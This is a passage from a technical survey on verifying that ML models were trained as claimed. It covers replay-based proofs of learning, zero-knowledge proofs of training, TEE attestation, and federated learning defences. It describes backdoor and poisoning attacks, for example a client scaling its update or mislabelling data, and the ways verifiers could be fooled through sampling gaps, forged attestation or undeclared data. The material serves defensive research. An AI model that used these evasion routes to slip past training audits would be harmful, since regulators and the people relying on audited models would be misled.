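Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples and $H$ is a hash function. Changing one character in one example gives entirely different starting weights and a different order, and the verifier can recompute both exactly instead of relying on a statistical test. The developer chooses $r$, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The developer can therefore still choose among about four billion seeds.

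Choi and colleagues also found a way to check checkpoints without retraining. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen, so they scored each example $d$ by

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on $d$ is 2.9, the score is 0.3. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, the average score for a block of training data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that block and then faded. A verifier can look for this pattern throughout the transcript. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

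The same pattern appeared in the three Pythia language models tested, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

A verifier can't use this test on data that the developer left out of the transcript, because it doesn't know what to test for. It has to replay suspicious intervals instead, and a small amount of undeclared data could escape notice. Choi and colleagues say their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is unknown in advance. They describe their tests as heuristics and an opening proposal, with no proof of robustness.

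Liu and Sharma later compared this memorization test with their own system of signed records and exact replay. The test did not reliably detect added data. Their system replayed 1% of the steps and detected nearly all additions large enough to poison a model.

### Newer versions

Some later designs remove the tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer computes at 64-bit precision and rounds intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most hardware differences. Occasionally, though, results from two GPUs fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounded to two decimal places, 1.2349999 becomes 1.23 but 1.2350001 becomes 1.24. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

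This gave identical weights on three types of GPU for ResNet-50 and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The trainer can then commit to its checkpoints with a Merkle root, which needs less than 1/140 of the storage of a proof-of-learning record that keeps the weights at every step. If the auditor's root differs, the two sides use binary search to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 10,000 checkpoints this takes about 14 rounds, and a judge then has to rerun only one interval. However, the auditor first has to repeat the whole run, and most GPUs are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

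*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* also requires an exact match, but only on stages the verifier picks at random after the trainer has committed to hashes of its checkpoints. To discourage lazy verifiers, the full scheme includes harmless deviations in the run and pays verifiers for finding them. The scheme's guarantee is economic, so it protects against people who cheat for money but may not deter someone with another motive.

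In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep a tolerance but apply it to gradients instead of weights. Before the job begins, they run the same training honestly on different GPUs and measure how much the gradients differ. They compare the whole distribution of differences, because a single distance can miss a large change to a few weights. Honest runs failed the check less than 0.5% of the time in the calibration settings, and at most 1.1% of the time with the same limits on other data and hardware.

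None of the attacks Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including one designed around the verification rule. Random audits added 14.3% to the computation. But they claim only to detect cheating that shows up in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored state. They also assume that most members of the auditing committee are honest and that the trainer has paid a large enough deposit. If a trainer could gain $1 million by cheating and had a 10% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $9 million to make cheating unprofitable. The required deposit is hard to calculate for a backdoor, since the verifier doesn't know what the backdoor is worth to the trainer.

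Liu and Sharma offer the most explicit formal guarantee. They prove a limit on the chance that a record with a given number of false steps will pass, and honest records always pass. As before, this assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the signing program. (The next section covers systems that rely on hardware for this.)

Exact replay fixes the main weakness of the 2021 scheme, because a false step fails whenever the verifier reruns it. The verifier can still miss a false step if it doesn't choose to rerun that step, as with the sampled cryptographic proofs in the previous section.

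### Replay compared with a zkPoT

| | Proof-of-learning and later replay systems | zkPoT |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier sees | Checkpoints, settings and the data for replayed steps | Commitments, public settings and the proof |
| Soundness | Heuristic with a tolerance; depends on sampling and other assumptions with exact replay | A false proof passes with negligible probability under cryptographic assumptions |
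| Privacy | Usually none from the verifier | Data and weights stay hidden |
| Trainer's cost | Mainly storage, plus slower arithmetic in some exact versions | Often hundreds or thousands of times the training time |
| Verifier's cost | About the same as training, for each step replayed | 5 to 103 milliseconds for the recursive proofs described earlier |
| Largest model tested | 23 million parameters in 2021; 2 billion for Liu and Sharma | 12 million for a proof joining full training steps; 13 billion for a single LoRA step |

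Privacy is the main obstacle for a lender with confidential records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* predicts that developers will refuse to hand over their data, weights and settings. Choi and colleagues favour the remedy it proposes, the trusted cluster described in the previous section.

But a regulator that sees the data can also judge whether it is genuine. The regulator might notice the invented borrower from the earlier example, whom a zkPoT would hide.

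## Attesting training with trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it runs. If the lender trains its model inside one, the regulator can check the signed statement instead of replaying the run, and the lender can keep its data and weights private. But the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip has to withstand tampering by the lender.

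### From start-up to signed report

Attestation is the process of producing and checking such a statement. On a server with several GPUs, it could work as follows:

1. At start-up, each GPU checks that its manufacturer signed its firmware. The processor hashes the software of a new virtual machine as it loads, so any change to the training program gives a different hash.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's own operating system never holds. Each GPU blocks outside access to its memory, and the chips encrypt everything they send each other.
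3. The regulator sends a fresh random number. The processor and GPUs sign reports containing this number and the hashes of their software, which shows that the reports are not old ones.
4. The training program hashes the data as it reads it, trains the model and hashes the final weights. The processor signs a report containing these hashes.
5. The regulator checks the signatures and compares the software hashes with those of the programs it has approved.

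*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the GPU signs reports. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100 and destroys all other copies. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which it creates at each reset and uses to sign reports. The regulator follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks that the company has not revoked any of them.

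Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a version of the last two steps. In simplified form, the final report is

$$\mathsf{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{code}),\, H(\text{data}),\, H(\text{settings}),\, H(w_T)\big)$$

where $k$ is the TEE's signing key, $H$ is a hash function and $w_T$ is the list of final weights. The program hashes each file while loading it into protected memory, so the lender cannot present one file for hashing and another for training. The tests used an Intel processor without a GPU, and the largest model had about 15 million parameters.

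A report made only at start-up would not be enough because it captures only the state before training begins, as Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *ExclaveFL*. Their system signs a record of every operation, with hashes of its input, code and output. If the lender edited the weights between two operations, the output hash of one record would not match the input hash of the next. Long runs need these linked records because servers crash and restart from saved checkpoints. In tests on training shared among several data holders, the system reduced throughput by less than 12%.

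### The case for trusted hardware

Like replay, training in a TEE works with ordinary code and needs no constraints. Duddu and colleagues ran PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, inside their TEE.

Training speed is also close to normal. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained a 41-billion-parameter model on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Switching on the protection lengthened each step by about 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. By comparison, VeriLoRA took 327 seconds to prove one LoRA step on a model a third of that size.

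The model only has to fit in the hardware's memory. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable GPU memory. If training takes 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, the server can train a model with at most 90 billion weights.

The equipment is also available now, as Microsoft's Azure cloud rents out virtual machines with protected GPUs (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*). Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check a signed report, but only the regulator who took part can rely on a ZKBoost proof.

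### Measured slowdowns for training

The published measurements differ widely:

| Test | GPUs | Model | Time per step, relative to unprotected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, emulated protection | 4 | Average of six models | 8.68× |
| Lee and colleagues, emulated protection | 4 | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 41.6× |
| Lee and colleagues, emulated protection | 4 | GPT-2 XL, larger messages | 3.03× |
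| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | 8 | 41B model, BF16 | 1.13× |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | 8 | 41B model, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 1.24× |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | 8 | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 1.11× |

NVIDIA had not released the drivers for protected training across several GPUs when Lee and colleagues did their work, so they wrote the encryption themselves as GPU programs. They checked on a single H100 that their version's running time was within 16% of the real system's.

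In the tests, each GPU trained on its own examples, and the GPUs then passed their gradients around a ring to add them up. Each GPU had to encrypt what it sent and decrypt what it received. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ exchanges per training step, each GPU performs $4k(n-1)$ cryptographic operations per step. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges, so with four GPUs, each performed 1,704 operations per step. Sending fewer, larger messages removed most of the delay. The GPT-2 tests also gave each GPU only one text at a time, so there was little computation relative to the encryption.

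The B200 results are a better guide because they come from the finished product. Asad and Grunseid found that calculations inside the GPUs lost no speed and the whole delay came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Their figures don't support their explanation for the larger FP8 slowdown, which is that FP8 shortens the computation, so communication takes up more of each step. The unprotected FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the BF16 step. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal performance, but for predictions, not training.

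None of these tests covers training across many servers. NVIDIA's encrypted links join at most eight GPUs, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Protected mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data for another server must pass through both servers' processors. The encrypted link between processor and GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second. In the 41-billion-parameter test, each GPU would hold roughly 10 gigabytes of gradients, so sending them to a second server would add at least a second to each step unless the GPU could keep computing during the transfer. A new standard for connecting devices securely would allow direct transfers, but the tested system did not yet support it.

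### When the lender owns the machine

Manufacturers designed this protection mainly for customers who rent computers and want to hide their data from the cloud operator. In a training audit, the party under suspicion may own the machine and have months of unsupervised physical access to it. Nertney says the H100 should resist basic physical attacks but puts sophisticated ones out of scope.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protections of deployed Intel and AMD systems and forged attestation reports that passed the standard checks. SecurityWeek reported that this also undermined attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the processor's TEE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD responded the same way. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025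 for a separate physical attack that was also outside the company's threat model.

Some risk would remain even if the lender were kept away from the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a 2026 attack that let a dishonest cloud operator forge AMD reports without physical access.

A lender that extracted a signing key could sign a report for training that never happened. Guo and colleagues propose keeping all signing keys in hardware that no software can reach, so that reading the TEE's memory would not help anyone forge a report. This suits a training audit, because the regulator needs the TEE to stop the lender from changing the computation, not from seeing it. The lender already knows its own data and weights. The full design needs small firmware changes that only the manufacturer can make. The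 version they tested on existing AMD chips gives slightly weaker guarantees.

Another precaution is to require training in a guarded data centre that the lender doesn't control. However, a report normally identifies a chip and its software, not the building the chip is in. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an employee of the blockchain company Ritual explains that anyone can run Google's published firmware on a private machine and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Intel is developing a way for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular chip. The regulator would then have to trust the operator as well as the manufacturer. That is reasonable when a lender rents its GPUs, but it doesn't help when a developer runs its own data centres.

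### Trusting the manufacturer

The regulator cannot check that NVIDIA destroyed its copies of the private keys, and it has limited means of inspecting the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component has public source code. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real chip and use it to sign false reports, and a government might be able to order a manufacturer to do this.

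This is a serious obstacle to verification between countries. Suppose country A makes the chips and wants to check a developer in country B. Country A can trust its own manufacturer, but the developer has the machines and may tamper with them. The developer may also worry that the chips leak its secrets. If country B wants to check a developer in country A, it has to trust a company subject to country A's laws. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that international verification cannot depend on any single firm's supply chain. They note that open chip designs would reduce this dependence, but countries would first have to agree on one.

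Two countries could instead run the same training on chips from rival manufacturers and compare the results. A single uncompromised machine would expose a false result, but each extra machine could also leak the data. The second run would double the computation, and both kinds of chip would have to produce identical weights. The replay system of Srivastava and colleagues produced identical weights across different NVIDIA GPUs, but only by using slower arithmetic.

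### Which failures come to light

A signed report shows that specific code ran on a specific device, if the device and its keys are sound, while a zkPoT shows that the committed data and model satisfy a set of equations, whatever machine produced them. An auditor reviewing the evidence later would therefore detect different failures with each.

| Failure | Signed report | zkPoT |
|---|---|---|
| A chip miscalculated during training | Still valid, because the code was correct | The lender cannot make a valid proof of the faulty result |
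| The lender extracted a signing key | A forged report looks genuine | There is no signing key to extract, though some proof systems have a setup secret that would allow forgery |
| The training program had a mistake | An auditor can find it by reading the program behind the hash | An auditor can find it by reading the public algorithm |
| The proof's constraints had a gap | Not affected | An auditor can find the gap, but not whether the lender exploited it |
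| The lender invented its data | Still valid | Still valid |

A gap in the constraints is easier to recover from than a stolen key. Once someone has corrected the constraints, the lender can make a new proof about the same commitments, as long as it can recompute the intermediate values. After a key theft, all undated reports from that chip become doubtful, and the lender has to train again on uncompromised hardware. Unless training is exactly repeatable, the report from the second run will not cover the model already in use.

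A signed report also provides information that a zkPoT lacks. It identifies the chip, and the regulator's random number shows that the chip signed the report after a certain time. This could help a regulator that wants to know how much hardware a developer is using.

### Combining attestation with proofs

One possible design would use a TEE to prepare the data and a zkPoT to prove the training. Preparation can involve judgements that are hard to express as constraints, such as whether a document contains personal information. Allen and colleagues describe running a language model inside a TEE to inspect private code and sign a verdict tied to the code's hash. A TEE could inspect training data in the same way and sign a commitment to the approved records, and the zkPoT would start from that commitment. The commitment should use a proof-friendly hash function such as Poseidon.

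If the lender broke the TEE in this design, it could add forbidden records to the dataset, but it still could not fake a training step. The overall claim would still be false, because it depends on both parts.

Using both methods to check the same steps would give stronger protection. The developer would train entirely inside TEEs and also prove a random sample of the steps. If the developer broke the TEEs' security and falsified some steps, the sampled proofs could still catch it, as long as they described the GPUs' own floating-point arithmetic.

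Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that TEEs on the GPUs could cover the traffic inside each server, which their proposed network recorder cannot capture. They have not built this. Duddu and colleagues say their verifier could accept zero-knowledge proofs alongside signed reports, but they did not test it. No published system appears to combine attested hardware with zero-knowledge proofs of training. The closest working designs combine trusted hardware with replay. One of these, described earlier, reruns sampled blocks of a fine-tuning run inside a TEE.

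## Proving client updates in federated learning

In federated learning, several organizations or devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, ten lenders might want one model for predicting defaults. A server sends them the current weights. Each lender trains for a few steps on its own borrowers' data and sends back an update, which is the change in its weights. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared weights, and starts the next round.

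A plain average gives a dishonest lender a lot of power. If nine lenders want to raise a weight by 0.1 and the tenth sends −5, the average is −0.41. The server can't inspect the data, which never leaves the lenders, and often it can't inspect the individual updates either. An observer can sometimes reconstruct training data from an update, as *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points out, so many systems use secure aggregation, in which each client masks its update and the server learns only the total.

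Zero-knowledge proofs can establish four different statements in this setting:

1. The client's update is within a size limit.
2. The client masked or encrypted its update correctly.
3. The server added up the updates correctly.
4. The client got its update by running the stated training on committed data.

Only the fourth of these statements is a proof of training, but researchers often conflate them. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists the first, second and fourth as ways to prove that an update is valid. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) uses the name "ZKPoT" for a proof of a model's accuracy.

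### Size limits on masked updates

Suppose three lenders work modulo 101 and want to change a weight by 3, 1 and −2. They add masks of 40, 25 and 36, which sum to 101, or zero modulo 101. The server receives 43, 26 and 34, which sum to 103, or 2 modulo 101, the correct total. The 43 alone reveals nothing about the first lender's update, because with a suitable mask it could stand for any update. For the same reason, the server would not detect it if that update were 50.

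In RoFL, the system of Lycklama and colleagues, a lender with update $w$ and mask $r$ instead sends two points on an elliptic curve:

$$(wG + rH,\; rG)$$

The first point is a Pedersen commitment to $w$. The server adds the first points from all lenders and removes the total mask, which leaves the total update times $G$. The total update is small enough that the server can find it by searching. The second point lets the server check the masks.

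The simplest limit on a client's update bounds each weight separately. The client proves that every weight it committed to lies in an allowed range, and the Bulletproofs proof system combines these checks into one proof. For 262,144 eight-bit weights, the proof contains 46 curve points, which take up about 1.5 kilobytes.

To prove that the update's overall length is below a limit, the lender also commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares add up to less than the square of the limit. With a limit of 6, the update (3, 4) passes because 9 + 16 = 25, which is less than 36. But the update (10, 1) would pass too, because 100 + 1 = 101, which is zero modulo 101. RoFL therefore also requires every number to be below the limit. This rules out the 10, and the squares of two numbers no larger than 5 add up to at most 50, which is too small to wrap around.

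RoFL can check only a random sample of the weights, which the server picks after the client has committed to its update. For an update of about 262,000 weights, this cut the client's proving time from 154 to 9 seconds. The sample size is based on the assumption that an attacker has to push at least 0.5% of the weights over the limit, in which case about 3,700 checks miss the attack only once in 100 million times. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) object to a similar scheme because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few weights by a large amount. If only ten weights were over the limit, 3,700 checks would catch the attack about 13% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues reply that such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Sampling can't be used with the limit on overall length, because a single unchecked number could make the total wrap around.

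RoFL also uses a 256-bit curve, the size that the NSA's advisory put in doubt. Anyone who broke the curve could recover $r$ from $rG$ and then read every recorded update.

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and sends one share of each to every other client. As long as enough clients are honest, the server reaches the right verdict on each update and leaves out any that fail. The method works for any public test built from additions and multiplications in a finite field, but the data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) reports a length check on secret-shared updates that adds only a few percent to communication, compared with 16 to 32 times for earlier approaches.

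### Correct masking

A lender can send a small update and still ruin the total by using the wrong mask. Suppose the first lender in the example proves that its update is 3 but adds a mask of 90 instead of 40. The server receives 93, and the total comes to 52 instead of 2.

Proving that each client generated its mask as instructed would take too much work, because the proof would have to cover the key exchanges between clients and the expansion of short keys into long masks. Bell and colleagues found that proving two weaker facts is enough. Each client proves that its message is the sum of a committed update and a committed mask. All the clients then jointly prove that the committed masks add up to the total that the server recovered. The server can combine the clients' answers because the commitments are additive, and the clients don't have to talk to each other.

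ACORN also has a more compact size proof. A whole number $x$ lies between 0 and $t-1$ exactly when there are whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

$$4x(t-1-x) + 1 = a^2 + b^2 + c^2$$

If $t$ is 8 and $x$ is 5, the left side is 41, which is 36 + 4 + 1. If $x$ is 9, the left side is −71, which is negative and so cannot be a sum of squares. A second, looser range check prevents wraparound. One short commitment covers the whole update, while RoFL needs separate commitments for each weight.

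If a check fails, the basic version of ACORN abandons the training round, so one malicious client could block training indefinitely. A second version removes the client that failed the check, but the number of communication round trips grows with the number of clients. *Armadillo* also removes such clients, and it uses a constant number of round trips.

### The server's sum

The server may cheat too, for example by dropping a client's update or inventing an extra one. In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), each client signs a Pedersen commitment to its update. The server sees the updates themselves and proves that the new total is the sum of the committed ones. For ResNet50, each round's proof took about 55 minutes to generate and roughly half as long to check.

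The clients probably don't need this proof. They can add the published commitments themselves, then check that the server's total, together with the total of the random numbers, opens the combined commitment. A general-purpose proof is more useful when the server does something more complicated than addition.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) describes a server that discards updates pointing in an unusual direction, averages the rest, and proves that it did both correctly. If the updates together point along (1, 1), an update of (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 and one of (−2, 1) has −0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the first and discard the second. The published proof hides which updates the server rejected and how many, which makes it harder for attackers to find the threshold. Across the poisoning attacks tested,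 accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes. The server still sees every update, and the method assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious.

### Local training

To prove the fourth statement, a client has to show that its update $u$ satisfies

$$u = \mathsf{Train}(w_t, D, s) - w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round, $D$ is the client's committed dataset and $s$ is an agreed seed. It must also show that the message it sent contains this same $u$. The starting weights are known to the server and the run is short, which makes this easier than proving a whole training run. But every selected client has to make a new proof in every round, possibly on a phone.

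Rerunning a client's training can't replace a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier would need the client's raw data. *OPFL* (2026) instead has clients commit to evidence about their training before the server chooses which parts to audit. Clients could also train in attested hardware.

VeriDP, the recursive system for private training described earlier, has most of the parts a client would need to prove its updates. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Bell and colleagues, each client trains on 1,024 images twice per round. At VeriDP's speed of 8.3 seconds per image for ResNet18, proving this training would take 4.7 hours per round, or about a month for 160 rounds. A size proof for the network's 11.2 million weights would also be slow, taking about 53 minutes at ACORN's speed if the time kept growing in proportion to the number of weights.

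| | Statement | Model size | Clients | Client's time per round | Client's data per round | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lycklama and colleagues | Size, masking | 262,000 weights (818,000 in the largest test) | 48 | 157 s | 75 MB | Backdoors and poisoned data |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Any public test of the update | About 10,000 weights for the data figure | 100 | 2.4 s for a whole round on MNIST | 94 MB | Seven poisoning attacks |
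| Bell and colleagues | Size, masking | 262,144 weights (818,000 in the largest test) | 500 | 76 s | 0.84 MB | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Server's sum | 23.5 million weights | 1–32 | 10–20 min to commit to ResNet18 | About 1.5 GB | None |
| VeriDP, applied to a client | Local training | 11.2 million weights | One prover | 4.7 h (estimate) | About 4 KB for the proof | None |

Several systems prove properties of the local model, but not how the client obtained its weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), a client proves how well its model performs, and the server requests the update only if the score is good enough. In *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), the clients agree on a rule, such as a maximum loss on each client's committed data, and prove that every update follows it. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) targets clients that skip training and resubmit old weights with a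 tiny change. Clients must prove that their model's predictions are correct and that its weights really changed, although adding random noise would satisfy the second requirement.

### Poisoning by honest training

A proof of local training is sometimes presented as a defence against poisoning, and it does stop clients from simply making up an update. Lycklama and colleagues show how damaging a made-up update can be. One client, chosen for one round, planted a backdoor in the shared model by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. The backdoor made the model read 7s as 1s, or label green cars as birds.

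However, a client that invents its data can get a huge update from a correct training step. The made-up borrower in an earlier section, with features (6, −10), moved the weights by (0.3, −0.5). A borrower with features (600, −1,000) would move them by (30, −50). A proof of training therefore also needs a limit on the data or the update.

Mislabelled data is harder to stop. A lender could label reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood as defaulters and then train as instructed. The proof would pass because the gradients would be correct for those labels. Lycklama and colleagues compared such attacks with made-up updates under a limit on update size. For common targets such as ordinary 7s, clients that only changed their data achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of clients that made up their updates. Forcing clients to compute their updates correctly would therefore remove only part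 of the threat that remains under a size limit.

The data also needs checking. George and colleagues suggest that each client register a commitment to its dataset when it joins, so that all later proofs refer to the same records. This would stop a lender from inventing new borrowers to suit each round, but the lender could still join with a poisoned dataset. An independent party, such as the credit bureau suggested earlier, would have to certify the records, and it would need its own evidence of who defaulted.

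### When a size limit is enough

A size limit works well when an attacker depends on sending an oversized update. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, it stopped every one-round attack, including three designed to get around it. Bell and colleagues cite another study that found size limits are enough to protect real deployments from attacks that aim to make the model worse overall.

The limit on update size has to suit the model. For handwritten digits, a limit of 1.0 blocked the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy, while 10 was too loose and 0.1 slowed training. Honest updates also shrink as training goes on, so Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the limit at 1.5 times the median update size. The median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the clients misreport their update sizes.

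Protection weakens as the attacker controls more clients. On the digits, the backdoor almost always failed when the attacker had up to 6.6% of the clients in each round, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%. Backdoors that target rare inputs are a bigger problem. One client that took part in every round trained the model to misclassify 7s written with a European-style crossbar. Despite the limit, this backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds, because few honest clients had examples that would correct it.

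On a network of hundreds of thousands of phones, an attacker with a few devices is unlikely to be chosen often enough for an attack that needs repeated participation. Limiting the size of each update then gives most of the protection with an overhead that phones can handle, and proving local training would add little.

Ten lenders training together would all take part in every round, so one of them could plant such a backdoor slowly. A proof of training on certified records could stop it, but a size limit or a proof of training on records that the lender supplied itself would not. Lenders are better able than phone owners to provide a proof on certified records because they have servers and records that an outside party can check.

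## Whether prover costs can fall far enough

Proofs of training now exist for several kinds of network, but proving a step still takes far longer than running it.

| System | Model | Input per step | Hardware | Proving time per step | Proof size | One proof for the whole run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 8 layers, 10M weights | 64 images | GPU | Under 1 s | Under 30 KB (early version) | Only for steps the prover has stored |
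| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10M | 16 images | — | 22 min | 1.36 MB | Yes |
| VeriDP | ResNet18, 11.2M | About 31 images | One laptop core | 4.3 min | 4 KB | Yes |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12M | — | — | 70 s | 165 KB | Yes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, model size not given | 2,048 tokens | 2–4 GPUs (80 GB) | 17–31 s | — | Yes |
| VeriLoRA, timed by Liao and colleagues | LoRA on OPT 13B | One text | One A100 (80 GB) | 249 s | Not reported | No |
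| VeriLoRA, timed by Xia and colleagues | LoRA on a 13B model | 2,048 tokens | One A100 (80 GB) | 327 s | Not reported | No |

The rows can't be ranked because the networks and hardware differ too much. Figures vary even for one system. The University of Waterloo page lists a minute per update for zkDL, and Liang and colleagues cite 15 minutes for Kaizen.

VeriLoRA's times need particular caution because a training step includes a forward pass, yet its times for a whole step are shorter than other systems' times for all or most of a forward pass. For a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds to prove most of a forward pass, while Xia and colleagues measured 95 seconds for an entire VeriLoRA step. At 2,048 tokens, the reported times are 803 seconds for a forward pass with zkLLM, an earlier system for proving predictions, and 327 seconds for a whole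 VeriLoRA step.

The overhead that Xia and colleagues report adds to the doubt. They found that a 2,048-token step on a 7-billion-parameter model took 11,100 times as long to prove as to run, which implies that running it took 23 milliseconds. A complete step needs about 55 trillion operations, which would take an A100 at least 180 milliseconds, so the step they timed seems to cover only part of the model. If the proof covers the whole model, the true overhead is at most about 1,400 times. If the proof also covers only part, proving a full step would take much longer than the table suggests. One sign that the proof is partial is that VeriLoRA spent 11.5 seconds opening the frozen weights of what should be 32 layers, while zkLLM spent about 12 seconds opening commitments for a single layer.

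### From steps to runs

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass at a batch size of 16 takes 3,125 steps. At 22 minutes per step, Kaizen would need about 48 days to prove one pass, and networks usually train for many. zkDL uses batches of 64, so it would need 782 steps, taking 13 minutes at one second per step or 13 hours at one minute per step. Srivastava and colleagues took 6 seconds per step to train and audit Kaizen's task by exact replay, which would be about five hours for the pass.

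Proving the lender's fine-tuning run of 1,000 LoRA steps on a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 2.9 days at VeriLoRA's 249 seconds per step. If those 249 seconds cover only one of the model's 40 layers, the proof would take almost four months.

The lender can shorten the wait by using more machines. Training steps have to run in order, but the lender can prove stored steps at the same time, so a hundred machines could prove Kaizen's 3,125 steps in about half a day. Merging the proofs in a tree would then take 12 rounds, instead of 3,124 in a chain. The lender can also split the proof of a single step by layer, as zkDL does.

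None of this reduces the total work. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved predictions at 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the proof over several machines. The lender would have to pay for all of those machines, so whether a full-run proof is affordable depends on the total computation.

### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues timed the parts of several provers and found that no single part dominates in all of them. For VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took 47% of the proving time at 64 tokens but 26% at 2,048. Lookups took between 27% and 39%. The share spent recomputing the model in field arithmetic to produce the witness rose from 4% to 16%, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length.

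Proving time is divided differently in other systems. In one prover, sumchecks took 80% to 85% of the time for a transformer block, and commitments and openings together took less than 6%. In ZKTorch, the accumulation system of Chen and colleagues, commitments took the largest share, 56%. In VeriDP, they took almost no time. Recursion adds work in the systems that join their steps.

Because proving time is divided this way, a large speedup in one component produces a much smaller speedup overall. If lookups take 39% of the time, eliminating them would make the prover only 1.64 times as fast. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU system that made sumcheck eight times as fast but the whole proof at most 1.64 times as fast, because the commitments became the next bottleneck. They also made four engineering changes to zkLLM. Some helped and others hurt, and together they reduced the time from 29.1 to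 29.0 seconds.

Memory capacity limits which proofs can run, even though moving data took at most 8% of the time in measurements by Xia and colleagues. DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of the host computer's memory to prove a 64-token prediction by a model with only 270 million parameters, and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. A training batch for a large model can contain millions of tokens, so a prover would have to process it in pieces.

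### The 500,000-fold estimate

The most prominent sceptics are Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, that paper puts the overhead of proving training at around 500,000 times the training itself. Baker and colleagues instead propose six layers of verification that rely on chip security features, monitoring devices and people. Liang and colleagues also call it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

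Kaizen's results fit the sceptics' estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead. By a rough count, one step of VGG-11 on 16 small images takes 15 billion operations, or about 1.5 milliseconds on a GPU that does ten trillion a second. Kaizen takes 22 minutes, almost 900,000 times as long. But by the same kind of count, zkDL's overhead is a little over 2,000-fold, and VeriLoRA's is at most 1,400-fold if its proof is complete. The sceptics' figure is believable for a recursive proof of a small network, but a poor guide to the best a GPU prover can do.

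Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that the overhead comes from proving everything in finite-field arithmetic. They estimate that preparing a run for sampled proofs would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. Those proofs would be affordable mainly because they check only a small part of the run, so they don't show that a proof of the full run can become affordable.

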